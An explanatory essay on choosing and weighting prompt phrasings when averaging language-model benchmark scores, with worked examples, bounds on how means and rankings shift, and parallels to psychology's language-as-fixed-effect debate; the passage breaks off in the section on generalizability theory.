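# Which population of prompts a language model evaluation should average over

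## Items, phrasings and the scores averaged over them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers, customers and governments judge these models largely by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking each reply, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model got right. The text that presents a task to the model is called a prompt. The same task can be worded in many ways, and a model's score varies with the wording, so a benchmark score describes a model together with a choice of wording. An evaluator who wants to depend less on that choice can average the scores over many wordings, but must then decide which wordings to include and how much weight to give each.

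### One question, three prompts

Take a question from a school science test: which planet has the shortest year, Venus, Mercury, Mars or Earth? (It is Mercury.) A benchmark might present it like this:

> Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
> A. Venus
> B. Mercury
> C. Mars
> D. Earth
> Answer:

A specialist who has worked with the model for a while, and who cares about getting a usable result, would probably write more:

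> You will answer a multiple-choice question in astronomy. Exactly one option is correct. Compare the orbital periods of all four planets before you decide. End with a separate line that gives only the letter of your choice.
> Which planet has the shortest year? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth

And a person on a phone might type:

> which planet has the shortest year, venus mercury mars or earth? settling a bet

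All three prompts have the same question, the same four candidate answers and the same right answer. Together with the scoring rule, these make up an *item*, which is a single test task. Each prompt is a *phrasing* of the item, one way of putting it to the model.

The first text also comes from an *instruction template*, which *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) defines as a string with placeholders for the input. The same template works with four chemical elements in place of the planets. The specialist's instruction would also work as a template after small edits. The casual message is harder to reuse, since a person asking about chemical elements would write a new message.

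A *prompt population* is the set of prompts that an evaluator wants a score to describe, with a *weight* for each. A prompt's weight is its share of the average, and the weights sum to one. One example is a file of twelve templates, each with a weight of one twelfth. Another is all the messages in which people ask a chatbot about school science, with each kind weighted by how often people send it. These two populations have little in common, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

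### The score table

The results of such a test fit in a table with a row for each phrasing and a column for each item. The entry Y(i,j) is 1 if the model answers item j correctly under phrasing i, and 0 otherwise. This notation comes from *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The small table below uses invented numbers, and its last row assumes that somebody has written a casual message for each of the four items.

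| Phrasing | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | S(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare template | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Specialist's instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Casual message | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last column holds the score of each phrasing, S(i), which is the mean of its row. With J items,

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y(i,j).$$

A conventional benchmark has only one row, which gives one phrasing a weight of one and every other phrasing a weight of zero. Mizrahi and colleagues found a single instruction template per task in MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, three widely used collections of tests. (A fourth, LMENTRY, averaged over three.) Using one phrasing would do no harm if the rows were all alike, or if a change of wording moved every model's score by the same amount, but neither is true in general. When Mizrahi and colleagues replaced "excludes" with "lacks" in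 an instruction, the performance of Flan-T5-large fell by 28% on average, while that of the larger Flan-T5-XL rose by 46%. Newer models can also move in opposite directions. *PROOF* (2026), a study of how reliably models reproduce facts, changed only the formulation and kept the fact, the answer options and the correct label fixed. An instruction to be concise lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 26.5 points and raised that of Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct by 14.8. These two are the extremes among the models tested, so they show the range of effects rather than the typical effect.

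*Multi-prompt evaluation* fills in more rows, which gives a distribution of S(i) instead of a single number. The evaluator can report its mean, spread, minimum or maximum. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who will use it. A model developer may want to know how stable the scores are across templates, whereas a company building one product on the model may care only about the best template it can find.

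The mean is the most common summary, and it depends on which phrasings are included. In the invented table, the mean of the three row scores is 0.75. With the model's answers unchanged, removing the casual message raises the mean to 0.875, while removing the specialist's instruction instead lowers it to 0.625.

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts, which contain no instruction, with ten prompts that state the task and the permitted answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 43.6% under the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points between prompts. Under the prompts with instructions, it averaged 57.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Two evaluators who each drew up one of these lists would report means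 more than 13 points apart and would disagree about whether the model is sensitive to wording. But on AG News, a test in which the model sorts news stories by subject, all three base models did worse with instructions than with the minimal prompts when the researchers read the answer from the model's probabilities.

### How much of the variation comes from the marking

The rows may differ mostly because the marking is bad, and this possibility needs to be addressed before debating the list. A model that replies "Mercury, easily, at 88 days" has answered the planet question correctly, but a marking program that looks for the letter B will count the reply as wrong. If some phrasings invite full sentences and others invite single letters, scores will differ between phrasings even where the model answers correctly equally often under all of them.

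In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, four with openly available weights and three commercial ones, on six benchmarks. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase the original prompts to produce 12 templates for each benchmark. ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond, which are multiple-choice science tests, shared one set of 12. NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), which call for free-form answers, had 12 each. The templates differ in the wording of the instruction, in whether letters or numbers label the options, and in the form of reply they request, but the text of the item stays the same.

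They then scored the models in two ways. The first, which they call heuristic, is the customary one. On the multiple-choice tests, it takes the option the model assigns the highest probability as the answer, regardless of what the model would have written. On NarrativeQA, it counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". In the second, they gave another model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the reference answer and the reply, and it judged whether the reply matched the reference answer.

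On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B under the customary scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Pecher and colleagues found that after an underspecified prompt, the probabilities of the answer labels are often so small that comparing them is close to picking at random, which likely explains part of the difference. In one template, Hua and colleagues asked for a reply beginning "I have chosen option". A model that complies will start with "I", so the probabilities of the option labels at that point may be a poor guide to which option it would go on to choose.

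Rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings for every pair of templates. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The table gives the averages for the multiple-choice tests. Its last column comes from a separate check, in which people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates.

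| Test | Customary scoring, four open models | Model as judge, same four | Model as judge, all seven | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |

The second and third columns are directly comparable, since the customary scoring covered only the four open models. They show that nearly all of the instability on ARC-Challenge was an artefact of scoring, while much of the instability on GPQA Diamond was real. Among four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8, so an average of 0.50 means considerably more reshuffling. The figures for all seven models look better partly because the seven are easier to rank. On ARC-Challenge the three commercial models scored between 0.94 and 0.96 and the open ones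 between 0.83 and 0.90, and a template that moves a model's score by a point or so cannot close that gap.

Hua and colleagues ran several checks on the result. On ARC-Challenge, the figures barely changed when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, or when more than 100 templates replaced the 12. Scores for two older models also varied much less with a judge (for Llama-2-7B-Chat the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.018), which counts against the idea that recent models are simply less sensitive to wording. On MATH, where the customary program simplifies algebraic expressions before comparing them, rankings were as stable under the program as under the judge, at 0.96 for both. So the problem is crude scoring rules rather than rule-based scoring in general. However, MATH is a mild test of wording, because its templates differ in little more than their worked examples and whether they label the problem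 "Problem" or "Task".

In the human marking, 73% of the questions across all six benchmarks got the same mark under every template, and Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But it also means that for more than a quarter of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, this was true of nearly half. The standard deviation can still be tiny, because S(i) is a mean over items, so a template that gains five questions and loses five others leaves it unchanged. Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge barely moved between templates, yet the mark changed at least once for 14% of the sampled questions. Someone who wants to know how good a model is overall can mostly ignore these changes, but they matter to someone who will ask a single question once.

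There are two reservations about the reassuring half of the result. First, the judge is itself a language model working from a prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that if a judge absorbs a benchmark's sensitivity, someone still has to measure how much sensitivity the judge adds. Second, and probably more important, Hua and colleagues changed only the text around each item. When Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves in *The Wording Effect*, answers flipped between right and wrong even with a model as judge.

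Scores also depend on phrasing when marking only requires counting. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) ranks eleven recent models on instructions to avoid something, using several wordings. Compared with the reference wording, the other wordings reversed the order of between 7.4% and 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth and DeepSeek V4 Pro climbed from seventh to third. An evaluator should fix the marking first, since this removes much of the variation with little effort, but scores will still differ between phrasings, so the choice of phrasings still matters.

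### Three candidate lists

Official guidance already ties the prompt to the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from a group of government-backed bodies, recommends prompts close to real-world usage where the test is about a model's usefulness in, say, a customer-facing application. Where the aim is to find out what a model is capable of, the guide recommends prompts that bring out its best performance. An average over many phrasings needs the same kind of decision, and there are three main candidates for the population behind it:

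- Generated templates, counted equally: a language model or a program produces a list of templates, and each gets the same weight.
- Instructions written by experts: people who know the task and the model write the prompts, often after trying several versions.
- Requests weighted by use: the evaluator takes the kinds of prompt that people really send, as recorded in the logs of a deployed model, and gives each kind the share it has there.

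The same model could get three different means from these lists, all computed correctly. What would a reader learn about the model from each one?

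## How the choice of weights changes a mean and a ranking

Each of the three lists yields a mean of something, and writing the weights down makes clear what that something is. Suppose an evaluator sorts prompts into a few kinds, which survey statisticians call *strata*. One stratum could hold generated templates, another the instructions that experts write, and another short casual requests. Let s(k) be the model's expected score on a prompt from stratum k, averaged over the items of the benchmark, and let p(k) be the weight of that stratum in the prompt population. The evaluation then tries to estimate

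$$\theta_p=\sum_k p(k)\,s(k),\qquad \sum_k p(k)=1.$$

This number is the *target quantity* (statisticians say "estimand"). When every answer is either right or wrong, it is the chance that the model answers correctly if someone picks an item at random and then a prompt for it at random from the population p.

Two evaluators who use different weights are estimating different quantities, so their means can differ without either being wrong. If an evaluator publishes a mean without stating p, readers don't know which quantity it estimates, so they cannot tell whether it is too high or too low, however carefully it was computed.

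The weights also don't have to match the number of prompts of each type in the test file. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates the target weights, which define what an evaluation estimates, from the sampling policy, which determines where it collects data. An evaluator might run 500 expert prompts and 500 casual ones to get a precise score for each type, and still give the casual ones 85% of the weight in the mean.

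Benchmarks typically treat all test items as equally relevant and take a plain average, as *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) points out. The paper's method instead learns a weight for each item so that the benchmark ranks models in line with an existing preference. These weights may help predict that preference, but they don't describe any population of prompts, so the weighted score is no longer the success rate on any particular set of prompts.

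### Two models under three sets of weights

Here are invented scores for two models on the three kinds of prompt. Both models answer the same items in every row, so the differences between rows come from the phrasing.

| Stratum | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.90 | 0.78 | +0.12 |
| Expert instructions | 0.84 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Casual requests | 0.60 | 0.74 | −0.14 |

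Model A does very well on tidy prompts and very poorly on casual ones, while model B does about equally well on every kind. The next table gives their means under three sets of weights. The weights in the last row are invented to represent a product whose users mostly type short messages.

| Weights (templates, expert, casual) | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.780 | 0.773 | A |
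| 0, 1, 0 | 0.840 | 0.800 | A |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 | 0.639 | 0.748 | B |

For model A, the mean in the last row is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.84 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.639. The models' answers are the same in all three rows. A company choosing a model for specialists should take A, and a company with a chat product for the general public should take B, which leads by 11 points for that use.

A leads if casual requests have less than 22% of the weight, and B leads if they have more than 46%, however the rest is divided between templates and expert instructions. Between those thresholds, the leader depends on how the rest is divided. An evaluator therefore often needs only a rough idea of the population. For example, someone who knows that at least half of all requests are casual can conclude that B is better for them, because even in the most favourable case for A, with half casual requests and half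 templates, B leads by 0.76 to 0.75.

"Equal weights" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which units are weighted equally. Suppose the test file contains twelve templates, two expert instructions and one casual message, and the evaluator gives each of the 15 phrasings the same weight. The casual stratum now has a weight of one fifteenth, and the means are 0.872 for A and 0.780 for B. A's lead has grown from less than one point to more than nine because the file contains more templates, which are easy to produce.

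### How far a mean can move

Suppose an evaluator has a mean under weights q and wants to know how different it would be under weights p. The difference is the sum of (p(k) − q(k))s(k) over the strata. Taking q(k) out of the bracket gives

$$\theta_p-\theta_q=\sum_k q(k)\left(\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}-1\right)s(k)=\operatorname{Cov}_q\!\left(\frac{p}{q},\,s\right).$$

The last step works because the ratio p/q has a mean of 1 under q. Multiplying each ratio by q(k) and adding up gives the sum of the p(k), which is 1. The middle expression is therefore the average of the ratio's deviation from its mean times the score, which is a covariance. The identity requires q(k) to be above zero wherever p(k) is. If the evaluator never tested a casual request, the score for casual requests can't be calculated from the other strata.

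The mean falls when the new population gives more weight than the old one to the kinds of prompt where the model does badly, and rises when it gives more weight to those where the model does well.

For model A, going from equal weights to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, the ratios are 0.15, 0.30 and 2.55. The scores differ from their mean of 0.78 by +0.12, +0.06 and −0.18. The covariance is

$$\tfrac13\big[(-0.85)(0.12)+(-0.70)(0.06)+(1.55)(-0.18)\big]=-0.141,$$

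which matches the fall from 0.780 to 0.639. The same change of weights lowers model B's mean by only 0.025, because B's scores hardly vary between strata.

An evaluator who doesn't know the scores in every stratum can still put a limit on the change. The *total variation distance* between two sets of weights is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k|p(k)-q(k)|.$$

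This is the share of the total weight that has to move to turn q into p. A unit of weight that moves from one stratum to another changes the mean by the difference between their scores, and that difference can't exceed the gap between the best and the worst stratum. Hence

$$|\theta_p-\theta_q|\le \mathrm{TV}(p,q)\times\big(\max_k s(k)-\min_k s(k)\big).$$

In the example, the casual stratum gains 0.517 of the weight, 0.283 from templates and 0.233 from expert instructions. Model A's scores have a range of 0.30, so the bound is 0.517 × 0.30 = 0.155. The actual change is a little smaller, 0.141, because moving weight from expert instructions to the casual stratum lowers the mean by only 0.24 per unit of weight, rather than the full 0.30.

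Total variation treats every shift of weight as equally serious, so it ignores how far apart the strata are when they lie on a scale. Moving weight from very easy prompts to slightly less easy ones should matter less than moving it to the hardest. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) therefore compares a benchmark with its intended population using the Wasserstein distance, which counts both how much weight has to move and how far along the difficulty scale. Templates, expert instructions and casual requests have no obvious scale, so total variation is the safer choice for them.

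Changing the population leaves a model's mean the same if the model scores the same in every stratum, or if the scores differ but the changes in weight happen to cancel. For example, model A's mean is exactly 0.780 both with equal weights and with a population of 75% expert instructions and 25% casual requests, even though 42% of the weight has moved. Only the first case is much use in practice, because nobody can count on cancellation without knowing both the weights and the scores.

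Survey researchers have a special case of this identity, and it carries a warning about large test files. Imagine a population of N prompts of which the file includes a fraction f. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) shows that the error of the file's mean equals the covariance between inclusion and outcome, divided by f. (This is the identity above, with equal weights on the whole population as q and equal weights on the included prompts as p. The ratio is then 1/f for the prompts in the file and zero for the rest.) The statistician Xiao-Li Meng split the same error into three factors in 2018, a decomposition that *Big data, big problems* (2021) applies to surveys of COVID-19 vaccination:

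$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma,$$

where ρ is the correlation between a prompt's inclusion and the model's score on it, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores in the population.

Even a small correlation between being in the test file and being answered correctly can make the file's mean badly wrong. Suppose a model answers 70% of a million real requests correctly, and the test file contains 10,000 of those requests. If the correlation is 0.02, the file's mean is 9 percentage points too high. The usual standard error for a random sample of 10,000 would be about half a point, so the evaluator would report a seemingly precise number that is far from the true mean for the million requests. Collecting more prompts in the same way would shrink the standard error but could leave the 9-point error unchanged.

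### When a ranking survives

The same algebra works for the gap between two models, with the column "A minus B" in place of the scores. If A is ahead in every stratum, every set of weights puts A ahead, so the choice of population doesn't affect the ranking. If B is ahead in even one stratum, giving that stratum all the weight puts B first.

Means and rankings can change independently. With weights of 75% on expert instructions and 25% on casual requests, model A has the same mean as under equal weights, but model B now scores 0.785 and takes the lead. Two models can also both lose 20 points under a new population and keep their order.

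When neither model leads in every stratum, the bound from the last section implies that the ranking holds if the current gap is larger than the total variation distance times the range of the stratum gaps. In the example, A leads by 0.0067 under equal weights (0.780 to 0.773), and the stratum gaps run from +0.12 to −0.14, a range of 0.26. The ranking therefore holds if less than 2.6% of the weight moves, but moving slightly more than that from templates to casual requests reverses it. The two means alone don't show how fragile A's lead is, because the threshold also depends on the stratum gaps.

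An evaluator with several plausible populations in mind needs to check only those, not every mixture of them. The gap between two models' mean scores is a linear function of the weights, so, as Hait notes, its largest and smallest values over all mixtures occur at the original populations. If model A is ahead under each of those populations, it is ahead under every mixture of them.

Hait also gives a real case in which changing the weights changes the models' means but not their ranking. The data come from Polo and colleagues, who released results for 15 models on MMLU under 100 prompt templates. The strata are MMLU's 57 subjects. One set of weights counts every subject equally, a second counts every item equally, and a third gives double weight to 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The leading model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scores 0.797 with subjects counted equally and 0.776 with the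 emphasis on science. All 15 models keep the same rank under all three sets of weights.

No weighting of subjects could reverse the top two models, because Llama-3-70B-Instruct beats the runner-up, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, in all 57 subjects, by margins between 0.3 and 31.6 points. The evidence for a stable ranking is weaker for the other models. Hait describes the three sets of weights as deliberately close variants of one benchmark, and a set that put most of its weight on a few subjects could well reorder the middle of the table.

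All of this assumes that both models face the *same* population. In live use they may not, because people change what they ask depending on the answers they get. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, constructs an example with an old and a new model that draft emails. Everyone starts with a routine request, and both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time. On difficult requests the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%, so the new model is at least as good on everything. However, the new model's routine drafts are more often excellent, and in the example an excellent draft leads people to bring a difficult request next, while a merely usable one leads them to bring another routine request. (People who get an unusable draft leave.)

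Each model is assigned 100 people. In the second round, the old model receives 80 routine and 10 difficult requests, and the new model receives 10 routine and 80 difficult ones. The new model is better but has a lower success rate in that round, 72.2% compared with 83.3% for the old model.

The difference of 11.1 points has two parts. On the old model's own mix of second-round requests, the new model would have succeeded 87.8% of the time, 4.4 points more than the old model. The change to the new model's own mix then lowers its success rate by 15.6 points. A benchmark estimates what Li calls the common-distribution effect, the difference between models on one shared population. A live experiment that assigns users to models at random estimates the induced-distribution effect, the difference when each model has its own population. Li proves that the same model wins both comparisons when the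 gap on shared prompts is large enough relative to the shift in prompts and to how much the new model's score varies between prompts. This condition has the same structure as the bound above.

The numbers in the email example are invented, and how strongly people adapt is an empirical question. But the example shows that comparing each model's success rate in its own usage logs is not a valid way to rank the two. The sum of p(k)s(k) can rank models by quality only if p is the same for both.

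### What happened when researchers varied the weights

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) is an early empirical study of how much benchmark results would change under other weights. The researchers observed that a plain average treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from some population of interest, which usually nobody has specified.

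They tested between 8 and 14 models on each of four benchmarks. In ANLI, models judge whether a statement follows from a passage. In HellaSwag, they choose the most likely continuation of a described event. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and in CNN/Daily Mail, models summarize news stories. Each test set had between 1,000 and 1,221 items.

First they checked whether the items were independent of each other. They recorded each model's result on every item, then compared these results with versions in which each model's results were randomly shuffled across items. Groups of items on which the same models succeeded and failed appeared more often than expected by chance, although on HellaSwag the evidence depended on which statistic they used. A benchmark with many such near-duplicates gives one skill a large weight, even though nobody chose that weight.

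Siska and colleagues then clustered the items by these records and tried three weighting schemes. The first kept only the most central item of each cluster. The other two kept all items and made each cluster's total weight proportional to its size, but one gave more weight to items far from their cluster's centre and the other to items close to it. Models moved by as many as 5 places, and the largest group had 14 models. Some of that movement may be noise, especially where a few central items represented the whole benchmark.

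Finally, they drew 100,000 sets of weights at random, with every possible set equally likely. A model's accuracy could change by up to 10% on ANLI, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, and by up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the draws, while there were practically no reversals on CNN/Daily Mail.

In practice, the random draws test only a narrow range of the conceivable populations, because each draw gives every item its own independent share of the weight. In a test of 1,200 items, a group of 400 starts with a third of the weight, and its share has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points across draws. Even 100,000 draws would practically never take it above 40%, let alone to 85%. Such draws mostly reflect the ordinary sampling error of a test with a limited number of items, and statisticians use them for that purpose under the name Bayesian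 bootstrap. For a model with 60% accuracy, the most extreme draws should lie about six points on either side, roughly the size of the published shifts. Likewise, two models that swap places in half the draws are probably tied.

Random weights change a ranking more when there are only a few strata. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) drew 10,000 sets of weights over the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with 4,576 models. With all sets equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of the draws when they kept the weights close to equal, and in 63% when they favoured lopsided weights.

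This happened although the six benchmarks overlap heavily. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. *ReLE* (2026), a study of Chinese-language evaluation, argues that rankings should withstand reweighting when a single underlying ability dominates the scores. That seems right for the overall order. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the new order agreed closely with the old one (a Kendall correlation of 0.946), yet the leader fell to fourth place. With thousands of models, many at the top are likely to be nearly tied, so the leader can change even when the overall order is stable.

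An evaluator cannot use either kind of random draw to choose a model. In the invented example, A leads B under 58% of all possible sets of weights, but a company whose users mostly send casual requests has no reason to prefer A on that basis, because its population is one particular set of weights. Comparing a few specific mixtures is more informative. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared sampling strategies that produce substantially different mixtures of subjects, and found that a model's accuracy varied between them by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean.

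In all of these studies the researchers changed the weights of items, subjects or whole benchmarks. Siska and colleagues call their items "prompts", but they used one fixed prompt template per benchmark, so their results contain no information about phrasing. The same algebra applies to weights on phrasings, because a weighted mean is calculated the same way whatever the strata are. Their method of checking whether a ranking holds under other weights also applies, but the sizes of the effects found in these studies do not carry over to phrasings.

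For phrasings, the effect of reweighting depends on how far apart the strata's scores are, which varies widely. With a model as judge, Gemma-2-9B's scores on ARC-Challenge were so close that no reweighting of Hua and colleagues' twelve templates could move the mean by more than about 2.5 points. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, moving half the weight from Pecher and colleagues' minimal prompts to their prompts with instructions would change the mean by 6.7 points. The weights within a list of similar templates therefore usually matter little. The weight given to kinds of prompt that the list leaves out can still matter a great deal, and a small spread among the listed templates doesn't show how the model would score on the omitted kinds.

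## From the prompts tested to the prompts a claim covers

An evaluator tests some prompts and then makes a claim about many more. The mean over the tested prompts can miss its target because there were too few of them or because they came from the wrong population. Suppose the evaluator draws n prompts at random from a population q, while the claim is about a population p. The expected squared error of the mean is then

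$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar Y-\theta_p)^2\big]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n}+(\theta_q-\theta_p)^2,$$

where σ_q² is the variance of single results under q. The part that depends on n is noise, and more prompts shrink it. The rest is squared bias, which more prompts leave as it is. The 9-point error in the earlier example of a million requests was bias of this kind.

It is also easy to miscount n. A benchmark with 10,000 items and one template has a large sample of items and a sample of one phrasing. If the evaluator draws I phrasings and J items at random and combines each phrasing with each item, the variance of the overall mean is

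$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{phrasing}}}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{IJ}.$$

Adding more questions does not reduce the error that comes from prompt phrasing. LLaMA-3.1-8B's scores had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across Pecher and colleagues' minimal prompts, so an evaluator who used just one of them would typically miss the average over such prompts by about that much, even with unlimited questions.

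### Clark's argument about nouns and verbs

Psychologists met this problem long before there were language models. In 1973 Herbert Clark named it the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, and illustrated it with a thought experiment that Edmund Coleman had proposed in 1964. An experimenter wants to know whether people do better with nouns than with verbs on some task, such as typing them quickly. Suppose that in truth there is no difference. The argument then runs as follows:

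1. The claim is about all English nouns and all English verbs.
2. The experimenter picks some nouns and some verbs at random, and every participant gets the same words.
3. Words differ from one another for many reasons besides their part of speech, so the chosen nouns will be a little easier or harder than the chosen verbs by accident.
4. Each additional participant measures this accidental difference more precisely.
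5. The significance test treats only the participants as a random sample. It therefore answers the question of whether new participants would show the same difference *on these words*.
6. So a significant result supports a claim about the chosen words, and the experimenter has no warrant yet for the claim about nouns and verbs in general.

A second experimenter using different words could find a significant difference in the opposite direction, and both results would replicate as long as each laboratory kept using its own word list.

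Suppose nouns and verbs are equally easy to type overall, but typing times vary between words with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. If an experimenter chooses 20 nouns and 20 verbs, the gap between their average times has a standard deviation of about 16 milliseconds. With a thousand participants, a gap of that size will often be highly statistically significant.

The remedy is to treat the words as a *random effect*, that is, as draws from a larger set, so that the margin of error accounts for chance in which words were drawn. Treating them as a *fixed effect* is legitimate if the claim covers only the words tested, or if other words would give the same result. The mistake is to compute the margin for a fixed list and then make a claim about the whole language. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme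 cases, tests that ignored one of the two sources of variation produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. With an intended rate of 5%, such a test would find a nonexistent effect at least half the time.

Forster and Dickinson found the corrected tests very conservative when the words varied little, so the tests miss real effects. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by matching words when they design the experiment, for example by pairing each noun with a verb of the same length and frequency. An evaluator comparing two language models can give both exactly the same prompts, so a prompt that is hard for both cancels out of the difference between their scores. The remaining risk is that the chosen prompts happen to suit one model better than the other.

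### Yarkoni's wider charge and the replies

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2022) extended the complaint from words to almost everything psychologists hold constant. He argues that researchers routinely treat their participants as a random sample, but few do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites they also mean to generalize over. Their statistics therefore support much narrower conclusions than the ones they report. He considers this mismatch between verbal claims and statistical models central to many of psychology's problems, including its failed replications.

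*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 38 commentaries on the article, and some commentators denied that there was a crisis. One argument for that view is that researchers can test a general claim without sampling from everything it covers. A claim about all stimuli implies a prediction for each one, so a narrow experiment can refute it. This is right, and it applies to prompts too. If a model fails under a single reasonable wording, that refutes the claim that it can do the task however people ask, but success under a single wording establishes very little about the others.

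Other commentators objected that random effects would not solve the problem, because adding one to a statistical model doesn't turn a hand-picked list into a random draw. If the stimuli left out differ systematically from those included, the margin of error will be wider but still centred on the wrong value. This seems to me the more serious objection for prompts, since casual requests differ systematically from benchmark templates, and we can't calculate the size of that difference from the templates alone.

 

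Researchers also disagreed about whether the trouble lies in the sampling or in the constructs, the abstract qualities that psychologists set out to measure. An evaluator faces the same difficulty with a phrase like "can count", because there is no population to sample from until someone says which lists and which ways of asking belong to counting.

### Two ways to ask GPT-4 to count

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, applied Clark's argument to claims about GPT-4. They generated random lists of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked the model how many times "mango" appeared. One wording put the question before the list, and the other opened with "Here is a list:", then gave the list and the question. They tested each wording on 500 new lists at each length.

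| List length | Question first | List first | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 20.49 |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 98.38 |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 82.18 |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 119.17 |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 12.03 |

A chi-squared test can show whether luck in the choice of lists could explain such a gap. At length 10, GPT-4 answered 445 of 500 correctly under one wording and 483 of 500 under the other. If the wording made no difference, we would expect 464 correct and 36 wrong answers for each. The test squares each departure from these expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. With the usual small correction for whole-number counts, the sum is 20.49. Luck alone would produce a sum above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and one as large as 20.49 about six times in a million.

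An evaluator who had used only the question-first wording would have reported 89.0%, with a conventional margin of error of 2.7 points either way. That margin accounts for chance variation from the choice of lists but not from the choice of wording, so Ball and colleagues call it a lower bound on the true margin.

If the two wordings were a random draw from all reasonable ones, the textbook 95% interval for the average over wordings at length 10 would be 92.8%, plus or minus 48 points. At length 30 the margin would exceed 100 points. The margins are this wide because two observations give almost no information about how much wordings vary. The thousand answers behind each comparison hardly help, since they all come from the same two wordings. So although the experiment is strong evidence that wording mattered, it provides almost no evidence about GPT-4's average over wordings.

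The choice of items also affected accuracy. When Ball and colleagues replaced the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy at length 20 fell from 48.2% to 29.6%, though they detected no difference at length 10. Attaching a person's name to each of 11 numbers raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median from 68.4% to 89.6%, but lowered its accuracy at sorting them from 94.9% to 52.0%. It would have been hard to guess in advance which changes were harmless, or even whether a change would raise or lower accuracy.

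These accuracies come from an old model that had to answer directly, without being prompted to reason step by step, on tasks that Ball and colleagues suspected were unusually hard for its type of architecture. They don't show how well current models count. But the argument about margins does not depend on the model's age, and wording still changes how recent models rank in the tests described earlier, where prompts told models to avoid something.

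### Generalizability theory

One wording is too few. An evaluator can calculate how many are enough using *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s for educational and psychological tests. The evaluator first states the *universe of admissible conditions*, the set of conditions that would be acceptable substitutes for those in the test. When the conditions are phrasings, this set is the prompt population.

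The next step is to split the variation in scores into *variance components*. If several models answer under several prompts, the score of model m under prompt i is

$$X_{mi}=\mu+\nu_m+\nu_i+\nu_{mi},$$

where μ is the overall mean, ν_m is how much better or worse the model is than average, ν_i is how easy the prompt is for all models, and ν_mi is how well this prompt suits this model, together with any remaining noise. Each of the last three has a variance. The reliability of a ranking based on n prompts is

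$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{mi}^2/n}.$$

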